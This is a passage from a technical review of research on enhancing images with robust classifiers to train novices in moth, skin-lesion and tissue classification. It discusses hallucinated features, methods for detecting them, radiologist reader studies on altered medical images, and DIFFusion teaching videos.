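This check uses absolute changes instead of squared ones, which can change whether an image passes. Suppose 100 values inside the mask change by 0.3 each and 5,000 values outside change by 0.01 each. The absolute changes add up to 30 inside and 50 outside, so the image fails. The squared changes add up to 9 inside and 0.5 outside, so only about 5% of the total is outside. Squaring gives more weight to strong, compact changes, the kind most likely to form a visible feature.

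Bender and colleagues compared their teachers on artificial images of a square on a plain background. The classifier was supposed to judge the square's brightness, but in the training data this was correlated with the background's brightness. Retraining with decisions from either the mask or a person improved the classifier. The best teacher was an "oracle", a second classifier trained on data without that correlation. Retraining with random decisions reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

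The square is an easy case for a mask because the relevant feature and the misleading one are in different places. Another of their datasets shows follicles, the ovarian structures that hold egg cells. Biologists tell growing follicles from dormant ones by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. An extra layer of cells and an increase in size would both fall largely inside the follicle's outline, so a mask around the whole follicle could not separate them.

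### Comparing patterns

Researchers who restore medical scans face a similar problem when they check a restored scan against a better one. Kc and colleagues, whose sharpened scan showed two loops of bowel instead of one, make this comparison patch by patch. This kind of measure should work well for enhanced photographs, because the source image is a complete reference. Measures that depend on what a scanner failed to record do not apply, because a source image has no unrecorded part.

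Because enhancement strengthens features on purpose, though, a useful measure should respond to new patterns more than to higher contrast.

Correlation does roughly this. Take the same small patch from both images and subtract its average brightness from each. That leaves a pattern *a* from the source image and a pattern *b* from the altered one, with correlation

$$r = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

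Doubling the contrast of a pattern changes its norm but not its correlation with the original. Drawing a new pattern lowers the correlation.

The table applies this to a patch of 10 × 10 pixels on a moth's wing. It assumes that random grain varies by 5 levels per pixel, for a norm of about 50, and is the same in both images and unrelated to the dot. The original dot has a norm of 100, and the strengthened and new dots each have a norm of 200.

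| What happens to the patch | Norm before | Norm after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing dot doubles in contrast | 112 | 206 | 0.98 |
| A dot appears on plain wing | 50 | 206 | 0.24 |
| A dot too faint to see becomes obvious | 51 | 206 | 0.43 |
| An existing dot disappears | 112 | 50 | 0.45 |

When the correlation is low, a rising norm therefore suggests an added feature, and a falling norm suggests a suppressed one. The faint dot falls in between, as expected, because its trace in the source image (a norm of 10) is only about twice what chance would typically produce.

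A change in a feature's size or position can lower the correlation between patches even when nothing has been added. If a dot's radius grows from 3 pixels to 4 in a picture with no grain, the correlation is about 0.62, although a person would still call it the same dot. An antelope's horn that shifts by its own width could score as low as a newly added horn. Patch comparison is therefore good for choosing places for a person to examine, but it can't establish on its own that a feature was added.

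### Checking feature by feature

The most direct approach is to list the features in each picture and look for any without a counterpart. An object detector, a program that draws a box around each object it finds and names it, can do this for whole animals. Researchers would run it on both images, match boxes that overlap and have the same name, and examine what is left. If the source image has one antelope and three buffalo, and the altered one has two antelopes and one buffalo, the perturbation may have added an antelope and removed two buffalo. To compare images of moths, researchers would need a program trained to mark wing spots and bands.

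Detectors give each box a confidence score and normally report only boxes that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a distant animal that scores 0.45 in the source image and 0.6 in the altered one would look like an addition, though it only became clearer. Checking the same spot in the source image with a much lower threshold would catch many such cases.

Detectors also make mistakes on ordinary photographs, so a raw count of unmatched boxes is misleading. Let *r* be the share of enhanced pairs in which the detector reports an addition, *f* the share of pairs without any addition in which it does so anyway, and *s* the share of real additions that it finds. The true share of pairs with an addition is then

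$$h = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

For example, if *r* = 15%, *f* = 4% and *s* = 80% (invented figures), *h* is 0.11/0.76, or about 14%. Researchers could estimate *f* from photographs altered only with an ordinary contrast tool, and *s* from photographs with an extra animal pasted in.

People can make the same comparison, and would notice things that no one had trained a detector to find. They should see the two pictures side by side in random order, without knowing which is the source image. Otherwise, someone who expects enhancement to add features may call a faint shape new in one picture and overlook it in the other. Some pairs should differ only in contrast, to show how often people report additions that aren't there. Asking viewers which features appear in only one picture, and which appear in both but are stronger in one, would give the separate counts of hallucinated, suppressed and exaggerated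 features that the L-WISE study lacks.

#### Checkers that share the guide's mistakes

A program used for checking should not make the same mistakes as the guide model, and the extreme case is checking with the guide model itself. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how often classifiers assigned counterfactual images to the target category when the images were made to change those same classifiers' answers. The rate was 99% for AlexNet, a standard network, and 84% for a robust ResNet-50. These figures show that the procedure usually worked, but not that people would recognise the target category in the images.

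Väth and colleagues therefore added a committee of other classifiers, which they too called an oracle. The "oracle score" is the share of altered images that the oracle and the original classifier put in the same category. The "oracle target accuracy" is the share that the oracle puts in the target category. They describe the oracle as a cheap, imperfect substitute for human judgement, and use it to separate real counterfactuals from adversarial patterns that fool one network.

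The oracle score can be high even when the intended transformation fails. If a cheetah fails to turn into a leopard and both classifiers still label the image "cheetah", they count as agreeing. Target accuracy avoids this problem, but it would not help much with enhancement, where "antelope" is the correct label whether or not a second antelope appears.

Väth and colleagues' oracle was also trained on the same data as the classifiers it checked, so both could have learned the same spurious cue. Suppose half of the patches that a guide treats as horns look like horns to people, and the other half look like nothing. If a checker accepts 90% of the horn-like patches and 10% of the meaningless ones, the chance that people would see a horn in an accepted patch is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. But if the checker shares the guide's mistake on half of the meaningless patches and accepts all of those, it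 accepts 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the meaningless patches. The chance then falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.55) = 62%, only a little better than the 50% before any check.

Networks with different training data and designs are less likely to make the same mistakes, but the same adversarial perturbation can still fool networks trained on entirely separate data. Nothing fully replaces asking people what they see in the images.

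### Limiting what can change

Another approach is to limit in advance which parts of the image can be changed, so that there is less to check. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) consider the task of altering a photograph of a jay so that a classifier labels it "bulbul", another bird. An earlier method changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Any of these changes could have caused the new label, and Sobieski and colleagues warn that viewers may settle on whichever explanation they already expected.

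Their method allows changes only inside a chosen region *R*, which has the value 1 inside and 0 outside:

$$(1-R)\odot x = (1-R)\odot x^*$$

Here *x*\* is the source image and *x* is the altered one. An image generator fills in the region while the classifier's gradients guide it towards the new category. Limiting the change to the head or the body then shows whether either alone is enough to change the classification.

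A user can draw the region or have the program select it. The program estimates how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output, adds up the estimates within each square cell and keeps the highest-scoring cells, up to a set fraction of the image. In one example, a region covering 5% of the image fell on a squirrel's head. But the estimates come from the classifier under study, so if it relies on dry grass to recognise antelopes, the selected region may well be grass.

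The same limit would be easy to add to enhancement by setting the gradient to zero outside the region before each step. If the region covers a tenth of the image, a budget of 10 produces changes √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large as it would if spread over the whole image, so the budget would have to drop to about 3.2 to keep the changes the same size. Confining the changes to the real antelope would prevent a second antelope from appearing in the grass and keep the buffalo intact, but enhancement could still add an extra horn to the antelope's head or a new dot to a moth's wing.

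To control what appears inside the region, a method has to work with named features. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build a layer of named concepts into a diffusion model. The model estimates which concepts are present in the image, then uses those estimates to remove noise from it. Users can switch a concept on or off, and a mask calculated from the model's gradients confines the edit to the relevant parts of the picture. They report that on benchmarks such as CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the edits changed the classifier's answer at least as often as earlier methods did, with less distortion.

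This gives a record of what someone asked the program to add, which enhancement doesn't provide. The record may be incomplete, however, because adding one feature can also add others. Bender and colleagues also worked with CelebA, and when they tried to change a classifier's answer from "not blond" to "blond", the counterfactual images at first showed added make-up. The hair changed colour only after they retrained the classifier. Oueslati and colleagues intend their method to preserve correlations between features, so switching on one concept could likewise introduce another that the user didn't choose. No one can control features that don't have a name. For moths, researchers would first need photographs labelled for each kind of spot and band.

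### Viewers who see only the altered image

Learners normally have no source image to compare against. It is unclear whether they could spot an alteration unaided, but several studies have tested specialists on medical images.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, asked five breast radiologists to identify altered mammograms by marking each image "real", "not real" or "unsure". An image generator had added signs of cancer to normal mammograms or removed them from mammograms of patients with cancer. These alterations were not made by gradient ascent on a classifier's output, so they may contain different flaws from those in enhanced photographs.

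The study had five sessions. The radiologists first looked at 100 mammograms that they knew were real. They then judged another 100 without being told that these were all real too. In the third session they judged 436 images, about half of them altered. In the fourth they were trained on 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, without further explanation. Finally, they judged 440 new images, again half of them altered.

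| Years of experience | Altered images caught, before | Altered images caught, after | Real images accepted, before | Real images accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before instruction, the radiologists caught 46% of the altered images on average. Their detection rates did not rise with experience, since the radiologist with 14 years of experience caught the fewest and the one with 7 years caught the most.

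Average accuracy was 64% both before and after instruction, so the group results don't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that instruction showed promise. Detection of altered images rose only from 46% to 49%, while acceptance of real images fell from 83% to 78%. The radiologist with 13 years' experience caught more altered images after instruction mainly by calling more images fake, including real ones. Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved, with detection rising by 16 percentage points while rejecting very few real images. Difference images may therefore show viewers what changed in one pair without teaching them to recognise alterations in other pictures.

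Viewers who know that some pictures contain invented features may start to doubt genuine pictures too. In the second session, where every mammogram was real, two radiologists called 40% of them fake.

Before instruction, the radiologists caught added signs of cancer about as often as removed ones, 46% against 43% on average. Only 38 images had signs removed, so the difference is too small to mean much. The radiologists also judged each image as a whole and did not have to point to the alteration. A radiologist could have answered "not real" because of an odd texture elsewhere while believing the added tumour was real.

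Similar results came from chest X-rays. In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) gave five radiologists 55 generated X-rays and 48 real ones. The generator had turned normal X-rays into ones showing an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a mass. The abstract reports that the radiologists recognised 53.5% of the generated images, but their individual results add up to 159 out of 275 (57.8%), which also appears in the text. Myong and colleagues found no significant difference from guessing.

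The radiologists named the condition more accurately on generated X-rays (73.7%) than on real ones (58.6%). The gain came from enlarged hearts and fluid. For masses, which are smaller, accuracy was lower on the generated images, though not significantly. Myong and colleagues suggest that the generator reinforced large, distinctive signs, which would count as exaggeration as defined here. Another possible reason is that some labels on the real X-rays may have been wrong, since programs had assigned many of them. If the generator did exaggerate the signs, the radiologists could use them even though they couldn't reliably tell that the images were artificial.

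#### Retinal images made with robust classifiers

In the study closest to L-WISE in method, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) altered photographs of the retina to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina's blood vessels. They made one set of images using only a robust classifier's gradients, as in L-WISE. They made another with a diffusion model, which kept the images realistic, and steered it with gradients from a robust and a standard classifier. This second method also included a penalty that discouraged large changes from the source image.

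The researchers also used the diffusion model to make a diseased retina look more diseased, which is very like enhancement. In the altered photograph, existing lesions were exaggerated, and hallucinated ones appeared that resembled small bulges in the vessels or spots of bleeding. When the researchers weakened the penalty, healthy retinas gained more and sharper lesions, and at the weakest setting the pattern of blood vessels changed as well. That pattern helps identify the patient, so comparing it with the source image is a simple way to notice that an alteration has gone too far.

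Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who worked with eye images then tried to pick out the altered photograph from a set of three. The other two were real photographs with the same diagnosis. Guessing would be right a third of the time. If someone recognises the altered image in a share *d* of trials and guesses in the rest, their score is

$$\text{score} = d + \frac{1-d}{3}$$

For images made with the classifier alone, the ophthalmologists scored 90.4% and the AI researchers 80.6%, so *d*, the share they recognised, was about 86% and 71% respectively. For images made with the diffusion model, the whole group scored 36.3%, so *d* was only about 4%.

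Experts could spot the classifier's images by the waves around the lesions and the unnatural lines where lesions had been. Enhanced images of moths and antelopes may contain similar flaws, which would help viewers realise that someone had altered them. But the experts were looking for a fake among real photographs for up to 20 seconds, while someone learning to name moths knows less and has a different task. The diffusion results suggest that adding a diffusion model to L-WISE would remove these clues.

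Participants found it harder to recognise diffusion images as altered when lesions had been added than when they had been removed. Ilanchezian and colleagues thought this was because the model smoothed the picture as it erased lesions and sometimes left traces of them. A small, well-drawn addition may not leave similar signs of editing.

In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 altered photographs showed disease serious enough for referral. They were right about 81% of the real ones and 78% of the altered ones. The researchers had chosen altered images that most participants had already taken for real. The sample was also small, so accuracy on altered images could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 88%. Still, the ophthalmologists generally interpreted the new lesions as disease. The researchers were testing whether the added features were convincing signs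 of disease, so they counted "diseased" as the right answer for an altered photograph of a healthy eye, even though it would have been wrong about the patient.

The experts did better on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. When scans had been altered to look healthy, the experts picked out the altered ones 66.7% of the time. The diffusion model had filled the cavities left by disease with convincing tissue but had not restored the normal thickness of the layers. Scans altered to show drusen, small deposits under the retina, had waves that were too regular. Noticing these errors takes knowledge of how a real retina looks as a whole. The AI researchers, who had less of this knowledge, did significantly worse than the ophthalmologists, and beginners would probably find the errors even harder to notice.

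## What novices learned from enhanced images

People can recognise an enhanced image by a feature that real examples don't have. If they learn to rely on that feature, it won't help them identify images without it. Talbot and colleagues trained novices partly on enhanced images but tested them only on unaltered ones, so the scores measure whether the training carried over to ordinary photographs.

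### Tasks and training

Each novice learned one of three tasks. Some learned to tell apart four species of *Idaea*, a group of small moths. Others learned to sort magnified photographs of skin into ordinary moles, melanomas, basal cell carcinomas (another skin cancer) and benign keratoses (harmless growths). The rest learned to distinguish two kinds of colon growth in microscope images, one harmless and one that can develop into cancer.

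Talbot and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. To qualify, people had to learn to tell two species of sea turtle apart. The moth and skin tasks used stand-in names for the categories (Ajax, Eris, Leda and Tyro), assigned at random for each person, so knowing the word "melanoma" didn't help. In the colon task, the answers were "benign" and "malignant".

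Training consisted of 128 trials in eight blocks of 16. On each trial, participants had up to ten seconds to choose a category and then learned the right answer. The test had 40 trials with new, unaltered images and no feedback. Most conditions had about 30 people, but the control groups for the moth and skin tasks had about 60. Only ten photographs of each moth species were available for testing, so everyone in that task must have seen the same 40 photographs.

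The full L-WISE method changed the first six training blocks in two ways. It enhanced the images, with a pixel budget that started at 8 and halved with each later block. It also chose easier images at first, ranking the images in each category by the guide model's logit for the correct answer and treating a higher logit as a sign of an easier image.

| Training block | Pixel budget | Gradient steps | Change per value, spread evenly | Images allowed |
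|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 5.3 levels | Easiest 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.6 levels | Easiest 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 levels | Easiest 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 levels | Easiest 55% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 levels | Easiest 70% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 levels | Easiest 85% |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | none | none | All |

If the changes were spread evenly, the images in blocks 5 and 6 would be practically unaltered, because an ordinary image file can't record a change of less than half a level. But changes concentrated on a small feature could be much larger. A wing dot of 28 pixels has only 84 colour values, so even a budget of 0.5 could darken it by about 14 levels.

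### Results of the full method

Talbot and colleagues report the benefit as a gain in accuracy above chance. If *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{L-WISE}} - c}{A_{\text{control}} - c} - 1$$

In the moth task, guessing would give 25% accuracy. The control group scored 47%, or 22 points above chance, and the L-WISE group scored 60%, or 35 points above chance. The gain in accuracy above chance is therefore 35/22 − 1, or 59%. The published figure is 57.6% because it was calculated from unrounded accuracies. The gain was 72.3% for skin lesions and 33.1% for colon tissue.

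These percentages look larger than the underlying differences. In the skin task, accuracy rose nine percentage points, from 38% to 47%. In the colon task, the results for the two categories imply a rise from about 63.5% to 68%. All three improvements were statistically significant, but after about ten minutes of training, the L-WISE group still got more than half of the skin lesions wrong.

The L-WISE groups also finished training 20% to 23% sooner, although they completed the same number of trials. During training, their accuracy rose at first, then fell as the images became harder and the enhancement faded.

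Fewer people withdrew when they had help. Six of the nine people who withdrew from the moth task were in the control group, which had less than a third of the participants. In the skin task, six of the 13 who withdrew were in the control group and none were in the full L-WISE group. If the people who withdrew were the ones struggling most, the control groups' scores are slightly too high and the comparison understates the benefit of the help.

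### Enhancement without selection

The full method combines altered images with easier ones, so its results can't show what the altered images contributed. For the moth and skin tasks, Talbot and colleagues therefore tested each part separately. They also tested versions with the images in shuffled order.

| Training | Moth test accuracy (95% interval) | Skin-lesion test accuracy (95% interval) | Moth training time |
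|---|---|---|---|
| Control: random, unaltered images | 47% (45–50) | 38% (36–40) | 14.0 min |
| Enhancement, fading out | 58% (55–61) | 45% (43–47) | 11.8 min |
| Enhancement, shuffled | 53% (50–56) | 39% (36–42) | 15.1 min |
| Selection, easy images first | 49% (47–52) | 44% (42–48) | 13.9 min |
| Selection, shuffled | 58% (55–60) | 45% (42–48) | 12.6 min |
| Full L-WISE | 60% (58–64) | 47% (44–50) | 11.1 min |

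Enhancement that faded out raised novices' test accuracy by 11 percentage points for moths and 7 for skin lesions. This is the study's best evidence that people learned something true from altered images. Any false features in the images did not cancel out the benefit.

Talbot and colleagues suggest two ways enhancement could help. It may draw attention to real signs of a category, such as the wing dots of *Idaea biselata*, or weaken features that distract from them. Neither explanation requires hallucinated features.

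#### What shuffling shows

In the shuffled condition, participants saw images prepared in the same way as in the fading condition, but images of the same category could swap places within the first six blocks. For example, a moth enhanced at a budget of 8 might appear in the sixth block, and one enhanced at 0.25 in the first. Both groups finished training with 32 unaltered images. Only the order differed, and shuffling cut the benefit from 11 points to 6 for moths and from 7 to 1 for skin lesions.

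The one-point difference for skin lesions was not statistically significant. The shuffled group's interval, 36% to 42%, includes the control group's 38%. A rough calculation from the two groups' intervals puts the true effect between three points worse and five points better than control. The shuffled images may have helped a little, but with about 30 people in the group, the experiment could not distinguish a small benefit from none.

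The selection results don't fit well with the idea behind L-WISE, that learners may benefit from starting with easy examples. Showing easy images first was no better than shuffling the same kind of selection, and for moths it was significantly worse (49% against 58%). In his thesis, Talbot concludes that selection probably helped because the images were easier overall. He uses the result as an example of how confirmation bias can affect the design of teaching methods.

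Another possibility is that the later images correct false impressions left by the earlier ones. Someone who starts with enlarged wing dots and then sees progressively smaller ones can learn how large the dots really are. With shuffling, strongly enhanced moths keep appearing until the last two blocks, which leaves less time to adjust. This would explain why order mattered for enhancement but not for selection, since unaltered images don't create false impressions. This is a guess, because nobody asked participants what size they expected the dots to be.

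#### Easier photographs as an alternative

Shuffled selection, which used no altered images, matched the accuracy of fading enhancement in both tasks. The full method scored slightly but not significantly higher than either. Its training time was 6% shorter than the next fastest group's for moths and 5% shorter for skin lesions.

Choosing clear photographs is therefore a reasonable alternative for a teacher who has plenty of labelled ones, and it carries no risk of hallucinated features. Talbot later extended this approach by using a simulated learner to choose and order unaltered skin-lesion photographs. People trained on the resulting sequence were more accurate than people who saw random sequences.

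### Results for each category

If people had learned a false sign of a category, it might show up in their mistakes. Recall, the share of a category's images that people label correctly, would fall if they used the label only when they saw a sign that real examples seldom show, such as an unnaturally large wing dot. Precision, the share of people's uses of a label that are correct, would fall if the false sign also appeared in other categories.

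| Category | Recall, control | Recall, L-WISE | Precision, control | Precision, L-WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Idaea seriata* | 43% | 63% | 46% | 52% |
| *Idaea tacturata* | 54% | 68% | 45% | 63% |
| *Idaea biselata* | 36% | 42% | 35% | 41% |
| *Idaea aversata* | 57% | 68% | 50% | 58% |
| Ordinary mole | 43% | 47% | 38% | 42% |
| Melanoma | 37% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 41% | 56% | 41% | 54% |
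| Benign keratosis | 30% | 43% | 26% | 39% |
| Colon growth, pre-cancerous | 66% | 70% | 58% | 60% |
| Colon growth, harmless | 61% | 66% | 59% | 61% |

Both measures rose for all ten categories. Talbot and colleagues caution that the groups were too small to detect differences between categories, but L-WISE did no obvious harm in any of them.

Among the moths, recall improved least for *Idaea biselata*, whose wing dots became visibly larger. Among the skin lesions, it improved least for ordinary moles, which strong enhancement tends to turn into smooth, uniform blobs. A conspicuous change to an image evidently doesn't guarantee a large improvement in learning. However, the differences could easily be due to chance, and these figures come from the full method, so some of the gains may be due to selection.

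An overall gain can also hide a smaller loss. If clearer real features added 15 points to a category's recall and false features subtracted five, the table would show only a gain of ten. Finding such a loss would require test images chosen for the purpose, such as *biselata* moths with unusually small dots.

### The pilot with stronger enhancement

Before the main experiments, Talbot and colleagues ran a pilot on skin lesions that used enhancement without selection. The pixel budget started at 20 and decreased linearly. The enhancement group's accuracy fell suddenly towards the end of training, when the images were no longer enhanced. On the test, the group did not do significantly better than the control group.

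Talbot and colleagues suspected that participants had learned exaggerated features and could not recognise the subtler versions in unaltered images. They switched to the schedule that starts at 8, and the later experiments succeeded.

This explanation is plausible, but Talbot and colleagues did not test it. The new schedule changed both the starting budget and the rate of decline. A budget that falls steadily from 20 to zero averages 10, while the six budgets in the final schedule average 2.6. They also ran their pilots on a different platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. They never compared several budgets within one learning experiment, so it is unclear how much enhancement is too much.

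The sudden drop in accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because unaltered images are harder and accuracy should fall when enhancement stops even if people have learned the right features. Novices in the shuffled condition of the main experiments also answered correctly more often when the budget was larger. Participants could also have done poorly on the test because strong enhancement made the training so easy that they never had to study the finer differences between lesions.

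Including some enhanced images in the final test would be one way to test the explanation. Participants who had learned exaggerated features should do much better than the control group on enhanced lesions but no better on unaltered ones, while participants who had simply learned little should do no better on either. The test would not distinguish exaggerated features from hallucinated ones, which could produce the same pattern.

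### Why the results do not settle the question about hallucinations

The experiments had no condition that separated images with hallucinated features from images in which existing features were only exaggerated. Nobody counted the hallucinated features in the training images either, so participants could have seen many, few or none.

The extra antelope is weak evidence of how common hallucinations were in the training images, because it came from the animal photographs. Those used a different guide model, a larger perturbation budget and an objective that ignored competing categories. Hallucinations could therefore be more or less common in the training images.

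How to interpret the success of enhancement therefore depends on how many hallucinated features the training images contained. If there were many, people learned well despite them, or perhaps partly because of them. If there were almost none, the experiment doesn't show whether hallucinations mislead learners.

Researchers could decide between these readings by preparing two enhanced versions of the same photographs with the same pixel budget. Human judges would check that one version only strengthened existing features and that the other also added new ones. Two groups of novices would each learn from one version and take the same test on unaltered images. If the two versions were otherwise equally easy to recognise, any difference in scores would be due to the added features.

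### A follow-up with pathology residents

Talbot's thesis describes the closest thing to a replication, a trial with 147 first-year pathology residents in the United States. The residents practised classifying prostate tissue as benign or malignant, and breast tissue as benign, atypical or malignant. Each case consisted of four images at three magnifications.

The trial used enhanced images differently from L-WISE. Residents in the assisted group first classified unaltered images and saw the enhanced versions only afterwards, with the correct answer. A button let them switch between the original and "exaggerated" images, so they knew the images had been altered and could see how. This should make them much less likely to form false beliefs about the originals. These residents also received easier cases first.

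| Time of test | Prostate, control | Prostate, assisted | Breast, control | Breast, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after training | 69.7% | 74.3% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| Two to three weeks later | 66.4% | 68.9% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| About two months later | 61.8% | 66.5% | 56.9% | 58.7% |

In the main analysis of the 121 residents who completed the first test for at least one tissue, assistance had a significant benefit for prostate tissue straight after training and for breast tissue at the second test. The other two comparisons at those times were not significant. The results at two months are harder to interpret because the assisted group had completed an extra training session by then. The assistance probably helped overall, but inconsistently.

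#### Separating enhancement from selection again

A second experiment is more informative about the altered images. Talbot gave the prostate task to 446 people without medical training, divided into four groups. The table shows their overall scores and a statistical model's estimates for cases that were easier or harder than average.

| Training | All cases | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
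| Control | 56.9% | 74.7% | 40.0% |
| Enhanced feedback only | 61.0% | 75.2% | 48.8% |
| Selection only | 63.1% | 83.2% | 43.9% |
| Both | 63.8% | 85.3% | 42.5% |

Enhanced feedback alone raised accuracy by about four percentage points, a small but statistically significant benefit. This increased the margin above chance (50%) by roughly 59%, close to what fading enhancement achieved for skin lesions in L-WISE.

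Almost all of the improvement came from the harder cases. The control group was right on only 40% of these, which is worse than guessing, so they must often look like the wrong category. Enhanced feedback raised accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The feedback may have taught people to distrust a misleading appearance without yet teaching them to recognise the correct category.

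Combining enhancement with selection removed this advantage on harder cases. Talbot attributes this to the selected training images, which never went beyond the 60th percentile of difficulty, so people in the combined group never saw enhanced versions of the most difficult cases. If he is right, enhancement has a benefit that choosing easier images does not.

These results also bear on the failed pilot. Enhanced feedback used a pixel budget of 20 throughout training, with no fading, and people still improved on unaltered images, so a budget of 20 does not always prevent learning. Seeing the unaltered image first, and being able to return to it, may have kept people from mistaking the exaggerated features for normal ones. The comparison is only suggestive because the tissue and the enhancement method also differed.

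#### Enhancement in a single step

Talbot tried to avoid hallucinated features by replacing the usual series of small steps with one large step, scaled down to fit the budget of 20. He reasoned that hallucinations build up because later steps use gradients from an already changed image and develop whatever has started to appear in it. A single step uses only the gradient of the source image. On selected prostate images, one step appeared mainly to strengthen what was already there, without the false structures that forty steps had produced.

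By the same reasoning, hallucinations in the L-WISE training images should have been most likely in the first block, which used 16 steps, and least likely in blocks 5 and 6, which used one step.

However, a single step does not always prevent hallucinations; whether it does depends on how the guide model responds to weak resemblances. In the earlier example, with an antelope of strength 3 and a tuft of grass of strength 0.5, the plain logistic score favoured the tuft from the start. One step with a budget of 2.6 would raise the tuft to about 3.05, as strong as the original antelope. With the shifted curve, one step with a budget of 2.9 would raise it only to about 2.25, whereas many small steps would raise it to 3.

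Talbot used only single-step images for the enhanced feedback in both the resident trial and the four-group experiment. The results therefore show that people can benefit from enhancement designed to avoid hallucinations, but not whether avoiding them improved learning.

#### What the residents thought

After the first session, 46% of the residents who had seen the altered images agreed that the images had helped, and 30% disagreed. About a quarter trusted the exaggerations to be accurate, another quarter were sceptical, and the rest were unsure.

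One resident wrote that the enhancement smoothed the cells and sometimes dulled the details of their nuclei, which made them harder to assess. This report calls this a suppressed feature, and it matters because pathologists use the appearance of nuclei to recognise cancer. Other residents could not tell what the colour changes were meant to highlight.

Another resident worried about having learned incorrect patterns, but that person was in the control group, had seen no altered images, and was complaining about the lack of explanations. In the final questionnaire, 43% of respondents asked for explanations or more feedback, such as arrows or a short note on the feature that decided the diagnosis.

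## Evidence from other altered or synthetic teaching images

A short video can partly replace the arrows and notes that the pathology residents asked for. If an image of one category gradually turns into an image of another, the features that change may be the ones that distinguish the two. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, used such videos to teach people to tell apart two kinds of butterfly and two kinds of simulated black hole. Unlike enhancement, DIFFusion gives an image the features of a different category, so it deliberately adds things the source image lacked.

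### Turning one category into another

DIFFusion builds its pictures with a diffusion model. At each step of removing noise, the model estimates a slightly cleaner picture and then adds a little fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t, c) + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture with *t* steps left, μ is the model's estimate, $z_t$ is the fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ is the strength of that noise. The list of numbers *c* describes what the picture should show. In DIFFusion, *c* comes from CLIP, a network that summarises the content of images.

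With random noise, the model would draw a different butterfly every time. Chiquier and colleagues instead work out the noise that leads back to one particular photograph. They make a series of increasingly noisy versions of it, then solve the equation for the noise that connects each version to the next:

$$z_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu(x_t, c)}{\sigma_t}$$

Running the model with these values and the photograph's own description reproduces the photograph. If only the description changes, the model draws much the same butterfly in the same pose, but with different markings. The new description is

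$$\hat{c} = c + \omega\,(m_{\text{target}} - m_{\text{source}})$$

where each *m* is the average CLIP description of a category's training images. The strength ω was 2 for the butterflies and black holes. Another setting skips some of the noisiest steps, which preserves more of the source image.

The difference between the averages includes everything that separates the two sets of photographs, even if it has nothing to do with the animals. Suppose a description had just two numbers, one for a line across the wing and one for greenery in the background. If Viceroy butterflies averaged (0.9, 0.6) and Monarchs (0.1, 0.4), the difference would be (0.8, 0.2). Doubling it and adding it to a Monarch's description would add a strong line and some greenery.

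When Chiquier and colleagues turned images of squirreltail, a grass that grows in dry places, into images of Canada wild rye, a grass that grows in humid ones, the background changed more than the plant. When they turned dachshunds into corgis, the dogs changed more than the landscape, although the landscape also changed. The researchers suggest that the two dog breeds look less alike than the two grasses do and stand out better from their surroundings.

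In the butterfly images, the method drew a black line across the wing of a Monarch. Entomologists use this line to recognise Viceroys, so it is both a hallucinated feature and a real sign of the category it was meant to show. The altered Monarchs also had smaller heads with fewer dots.

The black-hole images came from two families of simulations, MAD and SANE, which differ in how strongly magnetic fields hold back the infalling gas. Changing MAD images into SANE ones made the wisps of light stronger and more uniform. According to Chiquier and colleagues, black-hole experts had not identified such differences before. That makes the discovery more interesting but harder to check, because there was no accepted list of signs to compare it with. The project's web page, *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, presents both the wisps and the butterflies' heads as things "we learn" from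 the edits. The edits show how two collections of images differ, but an entomologist would have to check whether the butterfly species differ in the same way.

### What people learned from the videos

The user study had three groups of ten students, who volunteered in exchange for baked goods and knew nothing about either subject. Each student had three minutes to study. The control group spent all three minutes on a folder of labelled images from both categories. The other two groups spent one minute on the folder, then watched one minute of videos in each direction.

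One of these groups saw DIFFusion's edits. The other saw edits from the best competing method, which preserves the source image in the same way but represents each category by a made-up word that the program has learned. All three groups then sorted 50 images into two categories, so guessing would average 50% correct.

| Study material | Black holes, mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Butterflies, mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
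|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.6% (13.7) | 61.6% (22.8) |
| Labelled images and the competing method's videos | 77.2% (11.5) | 62.8% (16.8) |
| Labelled images and DIFFusion's videos | 90.8% (4.8) | 87.8% (10.4) |

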